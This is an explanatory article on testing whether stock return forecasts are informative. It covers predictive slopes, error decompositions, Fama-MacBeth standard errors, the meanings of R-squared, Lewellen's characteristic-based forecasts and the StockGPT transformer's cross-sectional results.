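# Testing whether return forecasts are informative: slopes, cross-sectional R-squared and lagged forecasts

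## How return forecasts are compared with outcomes

A return forecast is an estimate of the percentage that an asset, such as a single share, a portfolio or a whole stock market, will gain or lose over a coming period, often the next month. Investors use these forecasts to decide what to hold, and economists use them to study why some assets earn more than others. Forecasts can come from an analyst's judgement, a formula applied to company accounts or a neural network. They can all be checked the same way, by comparing each forecast with the realised return, which is the percentage the asset actually gained or lost over that period.

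Forecasts can be compared with outcomes across assets or through time. All the assets observed on one date form a cross-section. A forecaster can do well in a cross-section even in a month when every share falls, if the shares with higher forecasts fall less. A forecast for one asset, such as the stock market as a whole, has only one outcome per month, so the test is whether the market does better in months with higher forecasts.

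### Ranking, scale and profit

Suppose an analyst forecasts returns of 1, 2 and 3 per cent for three shares, which then earn 4, 8 and 12 per cent. The analyst ranked the shares correctly, but each return was four times the forecast. A colleague forecast 8 per cent for all three. This is a null forecast, which predicts the same return for every asset and so contains no information about which share to prefer. Yet the colleague's forecast has the smaller sum of squared errors, 32 against the analyst's 126.

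The usual test of whether anyone could make money from either forecast is a long-short portfolio, which buys the assets with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so the analyst's wrong scale does no harm, while the colleague has nothing to trade on. A correct ranking can still lose money, because the investor pays commissions, moves prices unfavourably by trading, and has to find someone willing to lend the shares. An investor who weighs the expected gain on each trade against its cost also needs the right scale, because a forecast of 1 per cent may look too small to act on when 4 per cent would not.

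So ranking, scale and profit need separate evidence. Regression bears on the first two.

### The line of perfect forecasts

The regression behind most of these checks comes from outside finance. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out to grade American business forecasts of 1953–63, the work of corporate economists, banks and financial magazines. They plotted outcomes against forecasts. If every forecast were exact, all the points would lie on the 45-degree line through the origin, which they called the line of perfect forecasts. Real points scatter, and one can fit a straight line to them by least squares:

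outcome = a + b × forecast + residual

The coefficient b is the predictive slope. A slope of zero means that forecasts and outcomes had no linear relationship. A slope between zero and one means that higher forecasts went with higher outcomes, but the forecasts were too far apart: outcomes differed by less, on average, than the forecasts did. A slope above one means that the forecasts were too close together. If b is one and the intercept a is zero, the fitted line is the 45-degree line and the forecast is calibrated.

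To test whether a forecast is informative, the null hypothesis is that the slope b is 0, and rejecting it is evidence in the forecast's favor. Mincer and Zarnowitz instead tested the joint hypothesis that the intercept a is 0 and b is 1, so a rejection counts against the forecast. They tested the two together because the slope can be 1 even when every forecast is 20 too low.

Their other contribution was to divide up the error. Call the error u, the outcome minus the forecast. The mean of u² is always the square of the average error plus the variance of u. Now put the fitted line in place of the outcome, which gives u = a + (b − 1) × forecast + residual. Least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with the forecast, so the two variances simply add, and the result is

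mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of forecasts + (1 − r²) × variance of outcomes

where r² is the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The terms are the bias, the slope component and the residual component. A forecaster could remove the bias and the slope component by replacing each forecast with a + b × forecast, if a and b stayed the same in future. No such rescaling touches the residual component.

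Mincer and Zarnowitz examined forecasts of gross national product (GNP, the value of a country's yearly output) from a source they label G. Over eleven years GNP averaged $458.1 billion and the forecasts averaged $459.9 billion, with a root mean squared error of $7.9 billion. Although the r² was 0.995 and the slope was 0.925, close to one, the slope component made up 54.8 per cent of the mean squared error. The residual component made up 40.6 per cent and bias 4.6 per cent.

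The slope was 0.075 below one, and the square of that gap is only 0.0056. But the forecasts rose with GNP, so their variance was large, about 6,160. Multiplying the two gives roughly 35 of the total squared error of 63. The exaggeration was slight (where G forecast 550, the fitted line gives 541), but it accounted for most of the total because r² was so close to one that there was little other error.

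Source E's forecast of business spending on plant and equipment had a slope of 0.605, so on average an extra $10 billion of forecast spending went with about $6 billion of extra actual spending. The joint hypothesis is rejected at the 10 per cent level. The slope is much further from 1 than G's, but the slope component was a smaller share of the squared error, at 44.1 per cent. That share also depends on how much other error there is and how widely the forecasts vary, so it cannot be used in place of the slope.

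### Why levels give a high r² and returns do not

Mincer and Zarnowitz gave little weight to an r² even as high as 0.995, because high correlations are to be expected in series with strong trends. They wrote that r² is "not a generally useful measure of forecasting accuracy". Anyone who started from last year's GNP and knew that it usually grows would have achieved a high r². E's forecasts of GNP had an r² of 0.972, but their mean squared error was 18 per cent larger than that of a mechanical extrapolation from past GNP.

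The same forecasts have a lower r² when they are restated as changes from the year before. Subtracting last year's GNP from both forecast and outcome leaves the error the same, apart from some uncertainty about last year's true figure. G's mean squared error went from 62.9 to 62.6, but its r² fell from 0.995 to 0.778, and E's r² fell from 0.972 to 0.412. The standard deviation of GNP over the period was $76.4 billion and that of its yearly changes was $14.1 billion, so the variance of the changes was about thirty times smaller. Since 1 − r² is the residual variance divided by the variance of outcomes, errors of the same size reduce r² far more when the forecasts are of changes. Zarnowitz (1983), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, therefore used percentage changes for every series with a strong upward trend.

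Returns are already percentage changes. A forecast that next month's share price will equal today's would have an R-squared near one over a long enough history, but it would be useless to an investor. The return removes the part of next month's price that is already known from today's. The rest is mostly news, and nobody can forecast much of it. Petersen (2009), in *Estimating Standard Errors in Finance Panel Data Sets*, repeated Daniel and Titman's regression of monthly American stock returns on four company characteristics, using 844,155 observations from 1968 to 2003. The R-squared was only 0.0008, yet all four coefficients were statistically significant. A tiny R-squared doesn't prove that a return forecast is worthless, and a large one is a reason to check for a trend or a mistake.

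### Calibrated and nearly useless, badly scaled and informative

Calibration alone does not make a forecast good, as an invented example shows. On one date, a large number of stocks earn returns with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and all averages are zero. One forecaster knows almost nothing and keeps the forecasts suitably close to zero, with a forecast dispersion (the standard deviation of forecasts across assets on one date) of 0.1 per cent. Another knows much more but makes forecasts that are five times too large. The fourth column shows the information coefficient, which is the correlation across assets between forecasts and realised returns.

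| Forecast | Forecast dispersion | Predictive slope | Information coefficient | Mean squared error | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | undefined | undefined | 100 | 100 |
| Modest | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.01 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Exaggerated | 10% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 160 | 96 |

The modest forecast is perfectly calibrated and improves on the null forecast by one part in ten thousand. The exaggerated forecast fails the calibration test badly, and its squared error is 60 per cent worse than knowing nothing. It is still the one to have. Anybody who multiplies it by 0.2 gets the lowest error in the table, and anybody who only wants to rank the stocks need not even do that. (Correlation is a stand-in for ranking, admittedly: two forecasts with the same order can have somewhat different correlations.)

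In real data, too, a forecast that fails a calibration test can be more accurate than one that passes. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared two models that forecast the daily variance of returns on a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2008 to 2022. These are forecasts of risk, not return, but the same reasoning applies. One model, HAR, uses price movements within the day, while the other, GARCH, is a standard model that does not. Dimitriadis and Puke's version of the Mincer-Zarnowitz test rejects calibration for HAR (p = 0.001) but not for GARCH (p = 0.991). HAR nevertheless forecast better, with an average penalty of 1.775 against 2.522 for GARCH, a statistically significant difference.

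To explain this, they split the penalty into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the penalty for the best constant forecast, which was 8.473 for both models. Discrimination is the improvement on that constant after correcting the forecast's scale, which was 6.732 for HAR and 5.951 for GARCH. Miscalibration is the added penalty for leaving the scale uncorrected. It was 0.000 for GARCH and 0.034 for HAR, which was detectable but trivial. When the penalty is squared error, miscalibration is the sum of the bias and slope components from 1969, and uncertainty minus discrimination is the residual component. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses the same split to define a general coefficient of determination, of which the ordinary R-squared is a special case.

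The joint test is useful because it needs no assumption about what the forecaster knew, and because a forecast that fails it could have been improved without more information. But Zarnowitz himself later called it weak, because predictions can be unbiased and still far from accurate.

### One regression per date

The standard way to combine comparisons across many stocks and months comes from Fama and MacBeth (1973), in *Risk, Return, and Equilibrium*. One runs a cross-sectional regression for each date, averages the results over dates, and calculates a standard error from how much the slopes vary through time.

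This example uses five invented stocks over three months. Each stock's forecast is the same every month to keep the arithmetic short. Forecasts and returns are in percent.

| | Forecast | Return, January | Return, February | Return, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Stock B | 0 | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| Stock C | 1 | 4 | −5 | 2 |
| Stock D | 2 | 4 | −4 | 5 |
| Stock E | 3 | 9 | −1 | 3 |
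| *Intercept* | | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| *Predictive slope* | | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *R-squared* | | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |

In January the average forecast is 1, and the individual forecasts differ from it by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each difference by that stock's return and adding the products gives 20. Dividing this by the sum of the squared differences, 10, gives a slope of 2. The same calculation gives a slope of 0 for February and 1 for March.

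The slope averages 1 and the intercept averages 0 across months, so these forecasts are calibrated on average, although they were not calibrated in any single month.

The standard error of the mean slope is the standard deviation of the slopes divided by the square root of the number of dates. The slopes 2, 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58. Dividing the mean slope of 1 by its standard error gives a t-statistic of 1.73. Researchers usually require a t-statistic of about 2 before they call a slope significantly different from zero, but with only three dates they should require 4.3.

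That last step does not use the number of stocks. *Regression-Based Tests of Linear Factor Models* (Cochrane, 2004) explains why. A standard error estimates how much the result would change if we could draw the history again. Since we can't, we can instead split the history in half and see how much the result differs between the halves, then split it into quarters, and so on down to single months.

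Fama and MacBeth tested whether riskier shares earn more by regressing the monthly returns of twenty portfolios on beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, which they estimated from earlier years. Later researchers replaced beta with a return forecast. The slopes in the original study were noisy. In 1935–40 an extra unit of beta brought on average 1.1 per cent more return per month, a large reward, but the monthly slopes had a standard deviation of 11.6 per cent, so six years of data produced a t-statistic of only 0.79.

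### When stocks move together

Subtracting each month's average return and then pooling all fifteen observations in the invented table into one regression again gives a slope of exactly 1. But the textbook standard error falls from 0.58 to 0.40, which raises the t-statistic from 1.73 to 2.5 and makes the forecasts appear significant.

The pooled regression's t-statistic is misleading because it can rise without any new information. If every stock is given a duplicate with the same forecast and the same returns, the pooled regression has thirty observations and its t-statistic rises to 3.8. The Fama-MacBeth slopes are still 2, 0 and 1, and their t-statistic is still 1.73.

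Stock returns in the same month tend to move together, so a good month for one car maker is likely to be a good month for another. The textbook formula for standard errors assumes instead that each observation is independent. Cochrane points out that if all the errors on a date are the same, a researcher with N stocks and T dates has only T independent observations, not N times T. He reckons that in most finance applications the uncorrected standard errors are often wrong by a factor of ten.

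Petersen got almost exactly that figure in a simulation of 500 firms over ten years, in which half the variation in both the explanatory variable and the residuals was common to all firms in a year. The true standard error of the pooled slope was 10.7 times the textbook estimate. The t-statistic passed a threshold in 81 per cent of the simulations, when it should have passed in only 1 per cent. The Fama-MacBeth standard errors were very nearly right.

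Removing each month's market-wide movement, as in the pooled regression above, takes out only what all stocks share equally. Errors within a month can still be correlated. A boom may lift makers of cars and refrigerators more than grocers, and if the forecasts happen to favour the manufacturers, a single piece of luck will look like hundreds of successes. In the Daniel and Titman regression, Petersen had already removed the monthly averages. The t-statistic on one predictor, the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, was 10.3 when he treated the remaining errors as independent, but 2.7 when he allowed any correlation among errors within each month. The predictor was still statistically significant, but the evidence for it was modest. Of the 207 papers Petersen surveyed from leading finance journals of 2001–04, 42 per cent made no adjustment for related errors.

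The Fama-MacBeth procedure assumes that the slope in one month is uncorrelated with the slope in the next. This is roughly true for one-month returns. It fails when a researcher regresses twelve-month returns on forecasts every month, because consecutive outcomes then share eleven months of returns. The usual remedy is the correction in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix* (Newey and West, 1986). It adds the covariances between slopes in different months to the variance of the average slope, up to a maximum gap the researcher chooses, with less weight on longer gaps. With a maximum gap of three months, the weights are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. If the slopes have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at those gaps, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 2 × (0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 2.4 and the standard error by 1.55, which reduces a t-statistic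 of 3.0 to 1.9.

The correction does not work when some companies have a lasting characteristic that affects both the forecast and the error. This shifts the slopes at every date, and therefore their average, in the same direction. The variation between slopes does not reflect that shared error, so the standard error is too small. In Petersen's simulation of this case, the Fama-MacBeth standard error was less than half the true one, and an adjustment based on the correlation of successive slopes made it slightly worse. He found no sign of the problem in the stock-return data, where a company's errors were practically uncorrelated from month to month. The problem is much more serious for slow-moving quantities such as company debt.

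### Several statistics called R-squared

Studies of return forecasts report at least four different numbers under this name.

- The r² of a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression is the share of the variance of outcomes that the fitted line accounts for.
- The average cross-sectional R-squared is the mean, over dates, of the R-squared of each date's regression (0.43 in the table of five stocks).
- The out-of-sample R-squared is one minus the forecast's squared error divided by that of a stated benchmark, on data that played no part in the fitting.
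- The R-squared for average returns is the share of the differences in assets' long-run average returns that a model accounts for.

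## Lewellen's stock forecasts: what the slope says

Fama and MacBeth ran a regression for each month to learn whether riskier stocks had earned higher returns. Lewellen (2015), in *The Cross-section of Expected Stock Returns*, used the same kind of regression to forecast the returns of individual American stocks, and tested the forecasts from 1974 to 2013.

For each month, Lewellen regressed stock returns on company characteristics that investors could already see when the month began. The coefficient on a characteristic, called its payoff, is the extra return associated with one more unit of that characteristic in that month. One month's payoff is mostly luck, so he averaged the payoffs of the previous ten years and multiplied the averages by each company's current characteristics. Suppose that companies with a book-to-market ratio one unit above average had earned an extra 0.4 per cent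 a month over the past ten years. A company two units above average today would then get 0.8 per cent added to its forecast, and its other characteristics would raise or lower the forecast in the same way.

Lewellen built three versions of his stock forecasts. The smallest uses only a company's market value, its book-to-market ratio and its stock's return over the past year. The next uses seven characteristics, including profitability and asset growth, and the largest uses fifteen.

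An investor could have calculated these forecasts at the time, but could not have known in 1974 which fifteen characteristics to use. Researchers discovered many of them later, often by studying returns from the same decades, so the early years of the test probably make the forecasts look better than they were.

### The slopes and the ten groups

Lewellen ran the test on all stocks, on all but the smallest companies (those below the New York Stock Exchange's 20th percentile of market value), and on large companies only (those above that exchange's median). The ranges in the middle column cover the three versions of the forecast.

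| Stocks | Predictive slope, 1974–2013 | Predictive slope, last ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Without the smallest | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Large only | 0.44 to 0.66 | −0.37 |

For all stocks, the fifteen-characteristic forecasts had a slope of 0.74 with a standard error of 0.07. The slope is more than ten standard errors above zero and nearly four below one, so the forecasts were informative but too spread out. Their standard deviation across stocks was 0.87 per cent a month, so a stock with a forecast one standard deviation above average tended to beat the average return by about 0.64 per cent a month (0.74 × 0.87).

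A few extreme forecasts can strongly affect a regression slope, so Lewellen also sorted the stocks into ten equal groups by forecast. The top group's average forecast was 3.09 percentage points a month higher than the bottom group's, and its average return was 2.36 points higher. The gap in returns was 0.76 times the gap in forecasts, which is close to the slope, so the forecasts overstated differences in returns by about as much at the extremes as they did overall.

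The forecasts did much worse in the last ten years, when the average slope was 0.38. A ten-year average has about twice the standard error of a forty-year one, but the true slope was probably still above zero. Among large companies, though, stocks with higher forecasts earned lower returns, if anything.

### When a forecast beats the null forecast

A slope of 0.38 is positive, but an investor who took those forecasts at face value would have made larger squared errors than one who predicted the same return for every stock. The reason takes a little algebra. On one date, let r be a stock's return minus the average return of all the stocks, and f its forecast minus the average forecast. Working with these differences means that the forecaster gets neither credit nor blame for the average return. The null forecast has f = 0 for every stock, so its mean squared error is the mean of r². For any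 other forecast it is

mean of (r − f)² = mean of r² − 2 × mean of rf + mean of f²

The mean of f² is the variance of the forecasts, var(F), and the slope b is the mean of rf divided by var(F). Substituting gives

reduction in squared error compared with the null forecast = (2b − 1) × var(F)

which is positive only if b is above 0.5. Han, He and colleagues (2018), in *What Firm Characteristics Drive US Stock Returns?*, trace this result to a footnote in Lewellen's article, and extend it to regressions in which larger companies count for more.

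Suppose a stock's forecast is 1 per cent above average and the slope is 0.5. Stocks with that forecast earn 0.5 per cent more than average, so the forecast is half a point too high and the null forecast is half a point too low. If the slope is below this 0.5 threshold, the null forecast is closer.

A forecaster can also multiply every forecast by some number s before using it. The reduction in squared error is then (2sb − s²) × var(F), which reaches its maximum of b² × var(F) when s = b. So the slope b is also the best shrinkage weight. In the next table, a calibrated forecast with a dispersion of 1 per cent is multiplied by different amounts.

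| Forecast multiplied by | Dispersion | Predictive slope | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.25 | −8 |

The forecasts in every row contain the same information, and multiplying them by that row's slope recovers the full reduction of 1. Shrinkage has nothing to recover only when the slope is zero, because the best multiple of such a forecast is zero. The table also shows that making a good forecast too small does less damage than making it too large, since halving it loses a quarter of its value and doubling it loses all of it.

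None of this affects the ranking of the stocks. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026), which forecasts monthly returns from 153 company characteristics and eight economic series, can therefore rescale its forecasts to calculate an out-of-sample R-squared and use the original forecasts to build portfolios.

For Lewellen's fifteen-characteristic forecasts, the formula gives a reduction in squared error of roughly (2 × 0.74 − 1) × 0.87², or 0.36, and the best shrinkage would have raised it to 0.41. Both are small compared with the null forecast's squared error, which is 225 if monthly returns differ across stocks with a standard deviation of 15 per cent.

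An investor also could not count on getting the 0.41, because the best weight is known only afterwards. Someone who multiplied the forecasts by 0.74 during the last ten years, when the slope was 0.38, would have done almost exactly as well as the null forecast. In general, forecasts multiplied by s beat the null forecast only if the slope turns out to be more than half of s.

The formula holds exactly on each date, but it may not hold for an average slope, which is what I have just applied it to for Lewellen's forecasts and what Han and colleagues apply it to for theirs. Forecasts with an average slope above 0.5 can still have a larger squared error than the null forecast if the slope tends to be low when the dispersion is high. Suppose the slope is 0.9 in a month when the dispersion is 0.5 per cent, and 0.3 in a month when it is 1.5 per cent. The average slope is 0.6, but the squared error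 is 0.2 lower than the null forecast's in the first month and 0.9 higher in the second.

### Why a higher t-statistic can belong to a worse forecast

Multiplying a forecast by five divides both its slope and the slope's standard error by five, so the t-statistic stays the same and can't show whether the forecast's scale is right. The t-statistic also tends to rise with the length of the test.

Even when two forecasts have the right scale and cover the same number of months, the less accurate one can have the higher t-statistic. Suppose both have a slope of 1. The first has a dispersion of 0.5 per cent and a standard error of 0.10. The second has a dispersion of 1 per cent and a standard error of 0.125, because it leans towards a few industries and so has more very good and very bad months. The first has the higher t-statistic, 10 against 8, but the second reduces squared error four times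 as much.

### What moves the slope away from one

The most common reason for a slope below one is noise. Lewellen's payoffs are averages of 120 erratic monthly numbers, so each of them is partly wrong, and their errors push the forecasts apart without pushing the returns apart. Treat a forecast as the return one would expect if one knew the true payoffs, plus an unrelated error. The slope is then

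b = var(expected return) / [var(expected return) + var(error)]

which is below one whenever there is any error at all. If noise were the only thing wrong with Lewellen's fifteen-characteristic forecasts, a slope of 0.74 and a dispersion of 0.87 per cent would imply that expected returns had a dispersion of about 0.75 per cent and the errors a standard deviation of about 0.44.

Each added characteristic brings another payoff to estimate, and so another chance of error. Han and colleagues used the same ten-year averaging to make forecasts from 94 characteristics. When they weighted stocks by market value, the slope for 1990–2017 was 0.31. They call such a low slope a direct sign of overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to past data that it reproduces chance patterns that will not recur.

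To fix this, they made a separate forecast from each characteristic and averaged the results. The individual forecasts were poor. With the same weighting, 42 of the 94 had negative slopes and only five had slopes that were significantly positive at the 5 per cent level, about as many as would be expected by chance. Yet the average of all 94 forecasts had a significantly positive slope, at 1.47 for 1990–2002 and 1.94 for 2004–17.

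Averaging cancels some of the noise, but it also shrinks the forecasts, sometimes too much. If a stock has two unrelated characteristics that each add 1 per cent a month to its expected return, the right forecast is 2 per cent above average. Each single-characteristic forecast is only 1 per cent above average, so their average is too, and the slope is 2. If the two characteristics were near-duplicates, 1 per cent would be about right and averaging would do no harm. Han and colleagues also tried averaging only the forecasts selected each month by the LASSO, a statistical method that drops predictors that contribute little. This gave slopes of 1.73 and 1.55 in the two periods. They could not reject a slope of one in either period, so the evidence that these forecasts were too close to the average is weaker than it looks from the slopes alone.

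The slope can also fall because payoffs change after the forecaster has estimated them. If every payoff halves, the slope falls to 0.5 even when the estimates contained no noise. This may be part of the reason the slope for the 94-characteristic forecasts fell from 0.63 in 1990–2002 to 0.05 in 2004–17. Han and colleagues say that overfitting got worse, but they also mention changes in the American market around 2003, such as faster company filings and automated price quotes, which probably made it cheaper for traders to exploit mispriced stocks.

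Their comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because the methods differ both in how they combine characteristics and in how far back their payoffs go. The original forecasts use payoffs averaged over ten years, so in 2008 they still relied heavily on payoffs from before 2003. The averaged forecasts use only the latest month's payoffs. Some of their advantage after 2003 could come from using more recent data.

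The slope alone is not enough to identify what is wrong with the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster doubles a perfect forecast, another adds as much noise as there is signal, and a third uses payoffs that have since halved. All three have a slope of 0.5, and all three should halve their forecasts. The first then has nothing left to fix. The second still needs a longer history to get better estimates, but a longer history would give the third more outdated data. Two faults can also cancel in the slope. If the second forecaster halves every forecast, the slope becomes one, even though half the variance of the forecasts is still error.

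A steady fall in the slope over time suggests decaying payoffs more than constant noise. Lewellen's last ten years fit that pattern, but they could also reflect hindsight in his choice of characteristics, since fewer of those characteristics were discovered using returns from the later test periods.

Recent forecasts by neural networks raise the same problem. Chalvatzis (2026), in *Which Past Matters?*, tested a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on up to 1,000 heavily traded American stocks between January 2025 and October 2026. Every half hour, it forecast the part of each stock's return over the next 5 to 120 minutes that five common factors don't explain. Chalvatzis trained twelve versions on different selections of past months and averaged their forecasts. The averaged forecasts had slopes between 0.12 and 0.25. Each slope comes from a single pooled regression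 for its horizon, without a standard error, so its precision is hard to judge. But all the slopes are well below 0.5, so giving every stock the same forecast would have produced a lower squared error at every horizon.

The network had some ability to rank stocks. At five minutes, the average correlation between the ranks of its forecasts and the ranks of the returns was 0.015. It fell from 0.037 in the first half of 2025 to 0.003 in the second, which looks like decay, although Chalvatzis refitted the models every month and does not identify a cause. Noise must matter too, because the twelve versions' forecasts had correlations of only about 0.47 to 0.61 with one another. If those forecasts were all equally dispersed, averaging them removed enough variance that a typical single version would have had a slope 35 to 50 per cent lower than the average forecast did.

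Chalvatzis did not multiply these forecasts by their slopes, although doing so would have lowered the reported squared error. Chalvatzis warns that anyone who rescales forecasts must estimate the correction from earlier outcomes and test it on later ones.

### How very small companies drive the result

An ordinary regression counts every stock equally, so a company worth $20 million matters as much as one worth $2 trillion. In a hypothetical market, tiny companies are 60 per cent of the stocks but only 3 per cent of the total value. The forecasts have a slope of 0.9 among the tiny companies, and a slope of 0.3 and half the variance among the rest. If the two groups have the same average forecast and average return, the overall slope is an average of 0.9 and 0.3, weighted by each group's share of the stocks times the variance of its forecasts, which gives 0.75. Weighting stocks by market value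 instead gives 0.33. Both slopes are correct, but the first mostly describes companies in which a large investor could hold very little.

Real forecasts behave in much the same way. These are the slopes that Han and colleagues report for the forecasts with 94 characteristics and ten-year average payoffs:

| Stocks and weighting | 1990–2017 | 1990–2002 | 2004–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, weighted by market value | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
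| Without the smallest, equally weighted | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| All, equally weighted | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Dropping the smallest companies has nearly the same effect as weighting by value. After 2003, almost all the evidence that these forecasts still worked comes from small companies. Lewellen's slopes fall less sharply, from 0.74–0.80 for all stocks to 0.57–0.64 without the smallest, and over his full forty years the forecasts clearly worked outside the smallest companies too.

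Small companies also affect profits. Han and colleagues built long-short portfolios from the top and bottom tenths of the same forecasts. With all stocks included and equally weighted, the portfolio earned 1.68 per cent a month in 2004–17, even though the slope of 0.48 was too low for the forecasts to beat the null forecast. The averaged forecasts were better calibrated, but the portfolio built from them earned less. When stocks were weighted by market value, the return of the ten-year-payoff portfolio fell from nearly 2 per cent a month before 2003 to about zero afterwards. So the forecasts could still rank stocks, but mainly small ones, which are the most expensive to trade.

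### Does a new forecast add anything?

A new forecast can have a perfect slope of 1 and still be of no use to someone who already has an older one. Suppose four stocks earn returns of −2, −2, 2 and 2 per cent. An old forecast of −1, −1, 1 and 1 has a slope of 2, and a new forecast of −2, 0, 0 and 2 has a slope of 1. Doubling the old forecast would have predicted every return exactly, so the new one adds nothing.

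To detect this, we test only the part of the new forecast that the old one does not explain. We first regress the new forecast on the old one across stocks. In the example, the fitted values are −1, −1, 1 and 1, which leaves residuals of −1, 1, −1 and 1. We then regress returns on these residuals. The slope here is zero. If the returns had been −3, −1, 1 and 3, it would have been 1, and the new forecast would have added information to the old one. With real data, we take both steps within the Fama-MacBeth procedure. Regressing returns on both forecasts together gives the same coefficient on the new one.

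Lewellen compares his models in this way. The method suits them well because each model contains all the characteristics of the smaller one, so the unexplained part of the larger model's forecast comes from the added characteristics and from the changes they cause in the other payoffs. The predictive slopes alone would be a poor guide, because a smaller model with less dispersed forecasts could have a better slope and still be less accurate. For all stocks, the fifteen-characteristic model has the lowest slope in the range, 0.74, but a forecast with a slope of 0.80 would need a dispersion of at least 0.78 per cent to reduce squared error as much.

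Han and colleagues use a related method called forecast encompassing. Start with the old forecast and move some fraction η of the way towards the new one:

mixture = old + η × (new − old)

The error of the mixture is the old forecast's error minus η × (new − old), so the best η is the slope in a regression of the old forecast's errors on the gap between the two forecasts. If returns tend to exceed the old forecast when the new one is higher, η is positive and the new forecast helps. If η is zero or less, the old forecast encompasses the new one. When the old forecast is the null forecast, η is the predictive slope b, so the usual test of whether b is above zero also tests whether the new forecast adds information to the null forecast.

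For 1990–2017, with stocks weighted by market value, the best mixture gave about 70 per cent of the weight to the averaged forecasts and 30 per cent to the ten-year-payoff forecasts, both significantly above zero. For 2004–17, the averaged forecasts got close to 100 per cent of the weight and the ten-year-payoff forecasts close to zero. With all stocks weighted equally, each kind of forecast added information to the other in both periods.

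These weights reflect a forecast's scale as well as its information, so Han and colleagues are not quite right to read them as measures of information. The two weights must add up to one, so a forecast can lose weight merely because its scale is wrong. If the old forecast is exactly twice a calibrated new one, they contain the same information, and the residual test would find nothing new in either. Yet the best mixture gives all the weight to the new forecast. This probably matters little for the 2004–17 results, since the ten-year-payoff forecasts had a slope of 0.05 and hardly any relationship with returns. It is more of a concern for 1990–2002, when those forecasts were informative but exaggerated and the averaged ones, if anything, varied too little.

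*Cross-sectional expected returns* (Han, He and colleagues, 2024) is a later version of this work by the same group. It covers more than 200 characteristics over 1970–2021 and uses the encompassing test as one of its three measures of forecast quality. The group's method, which combines LASSO selection with averaging, forecast returns more accurately than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a deep neural network, though accuracy comparisons also depend on the forecasts' scale.

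Other researchers compare a new forecast with simple predictors instead of a rival model. *Structured Event Representation and Stock Return Predictability* (2025) regresses returns on a model's forecast and each stock's average return over several recent periods. These periods run from one week to one month in the daily tests and from one to six months in the weekly tests. A significant coefficient on the forecast then means that it contains information beyond the tendency of recent winners to keep rising or fall back. But a forecast that merely restated book-to-market ratios could also pass this test, because the regression doesn't control for them.

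## StockGPT's forecasts: what cross-sectional R-squared says

Lewellen had to pick company characteristics before estimating their payoffs with a regression. Mai (2024), in *StockGPT*, gave a neural network only each stock's past returns and let it find any patterns in them. StockGPT is a very small transformer with 0.93 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Mai trained it on a laptop.

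### From past returns to a forecast

A language model predicts the next word from a fixed vocabulary. Mai made a vocabulary for returns by sorting them into 402 bins, nearly all half a percentage point wide. Returns of 4.8 and 5 per cent both fall in the bin from 4.5 to 5, which is represented by its midpoint, 4.75. The network takes a stock's last 256 daily returns, about a year's worth, and gives each bin a probability for the next day. The forecast is the average of the bin midpoints, weighted by these probabilities, so it can be much finer than the bins. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bin just below zero to the bin just above it raises the forecast by 0.005 percentage points.

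The training data were about 50 million daily returns on American stocks from 1926 to 2000. Mai tested the network on about 20 million returns from 2001 to 2023 and never retrained it. The main results come from a version trained only on stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which had a lower error on returns from 1991 to 2000 than a version trained on all stocks. Returns from the test period therefore had no part in fitting the network. (No investor in 2001 could have built it, though, because the transformer dates from 2017.)

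### The next-day test

Mai applied the Fama-MacBeth procedure to each trading day's returns and the forecasts made at the previous day's close. The average slope was 0.50, with a t-statistic of 25.18, so the forecasts were clearly informative.

A slope of 0.50 is at the threshold for beating the null forecast, so without shrinkage StockGPT's forecasts would have brought roughly no gain in squared error. Noise and patterns that faded after 2000 could both explain the low slope. The bins may also contribute, because a return of exactly zero falls in the bin that ends at zero and so counts as −0.25 per cent. A rarely traded share whose price seldom changes would tend to get a low forecast for that reason alone.

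The average cross-sectional R-squared was 1.19 per cent. Mai takes the square root and calls this equivalent to an 11 per cent correlation between forecasts and returns, but the square root of an average R-squared is not an average correlation, and here the two differ greatly. If the 11 per cent figure were right, StockGPT would be more than five times as good as the forecasts that Jiang, Kelly and Xiu made by applying language models to news, for which Mai cites a correlation of about 2 per cent.

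### The information coefficient

The information coefficient, the correlation across stocks on one date, is the slope with the units taken out:

information coefficient = predictive slope × forecast dispersion ÷ dispersion of returns

Rescaling the forecasts therefore does not change the coefficient. *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models* (Zhang, Guo and Cao, 2020) makes the same point by rescaling forecasts and returns to a standard deviation of one, which makes the slope equal to the correlation. Many researchers instead correlate the ranks of the forecasts with the ranks of the returns, so that a few extreme returns cannot dominate. In the paper's simulations, which use normally distributed returns, the two versions gave practically identical results.

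Zhang and colleagues say that even a stellar model often has an information coefficient of only 0.05 or 0.1, so we can learn very little from a single date. With 500 stocks and a true coefficient of 0.05, the measured value falls between about −0.04 and 0.14 in 95 per cent of cases. Even with 5,000 stocks, the measured value can easily be negative when the true coefficient is 0.01.

So researchers average over many dates, and it matters whether they average the coefficients or their squares.

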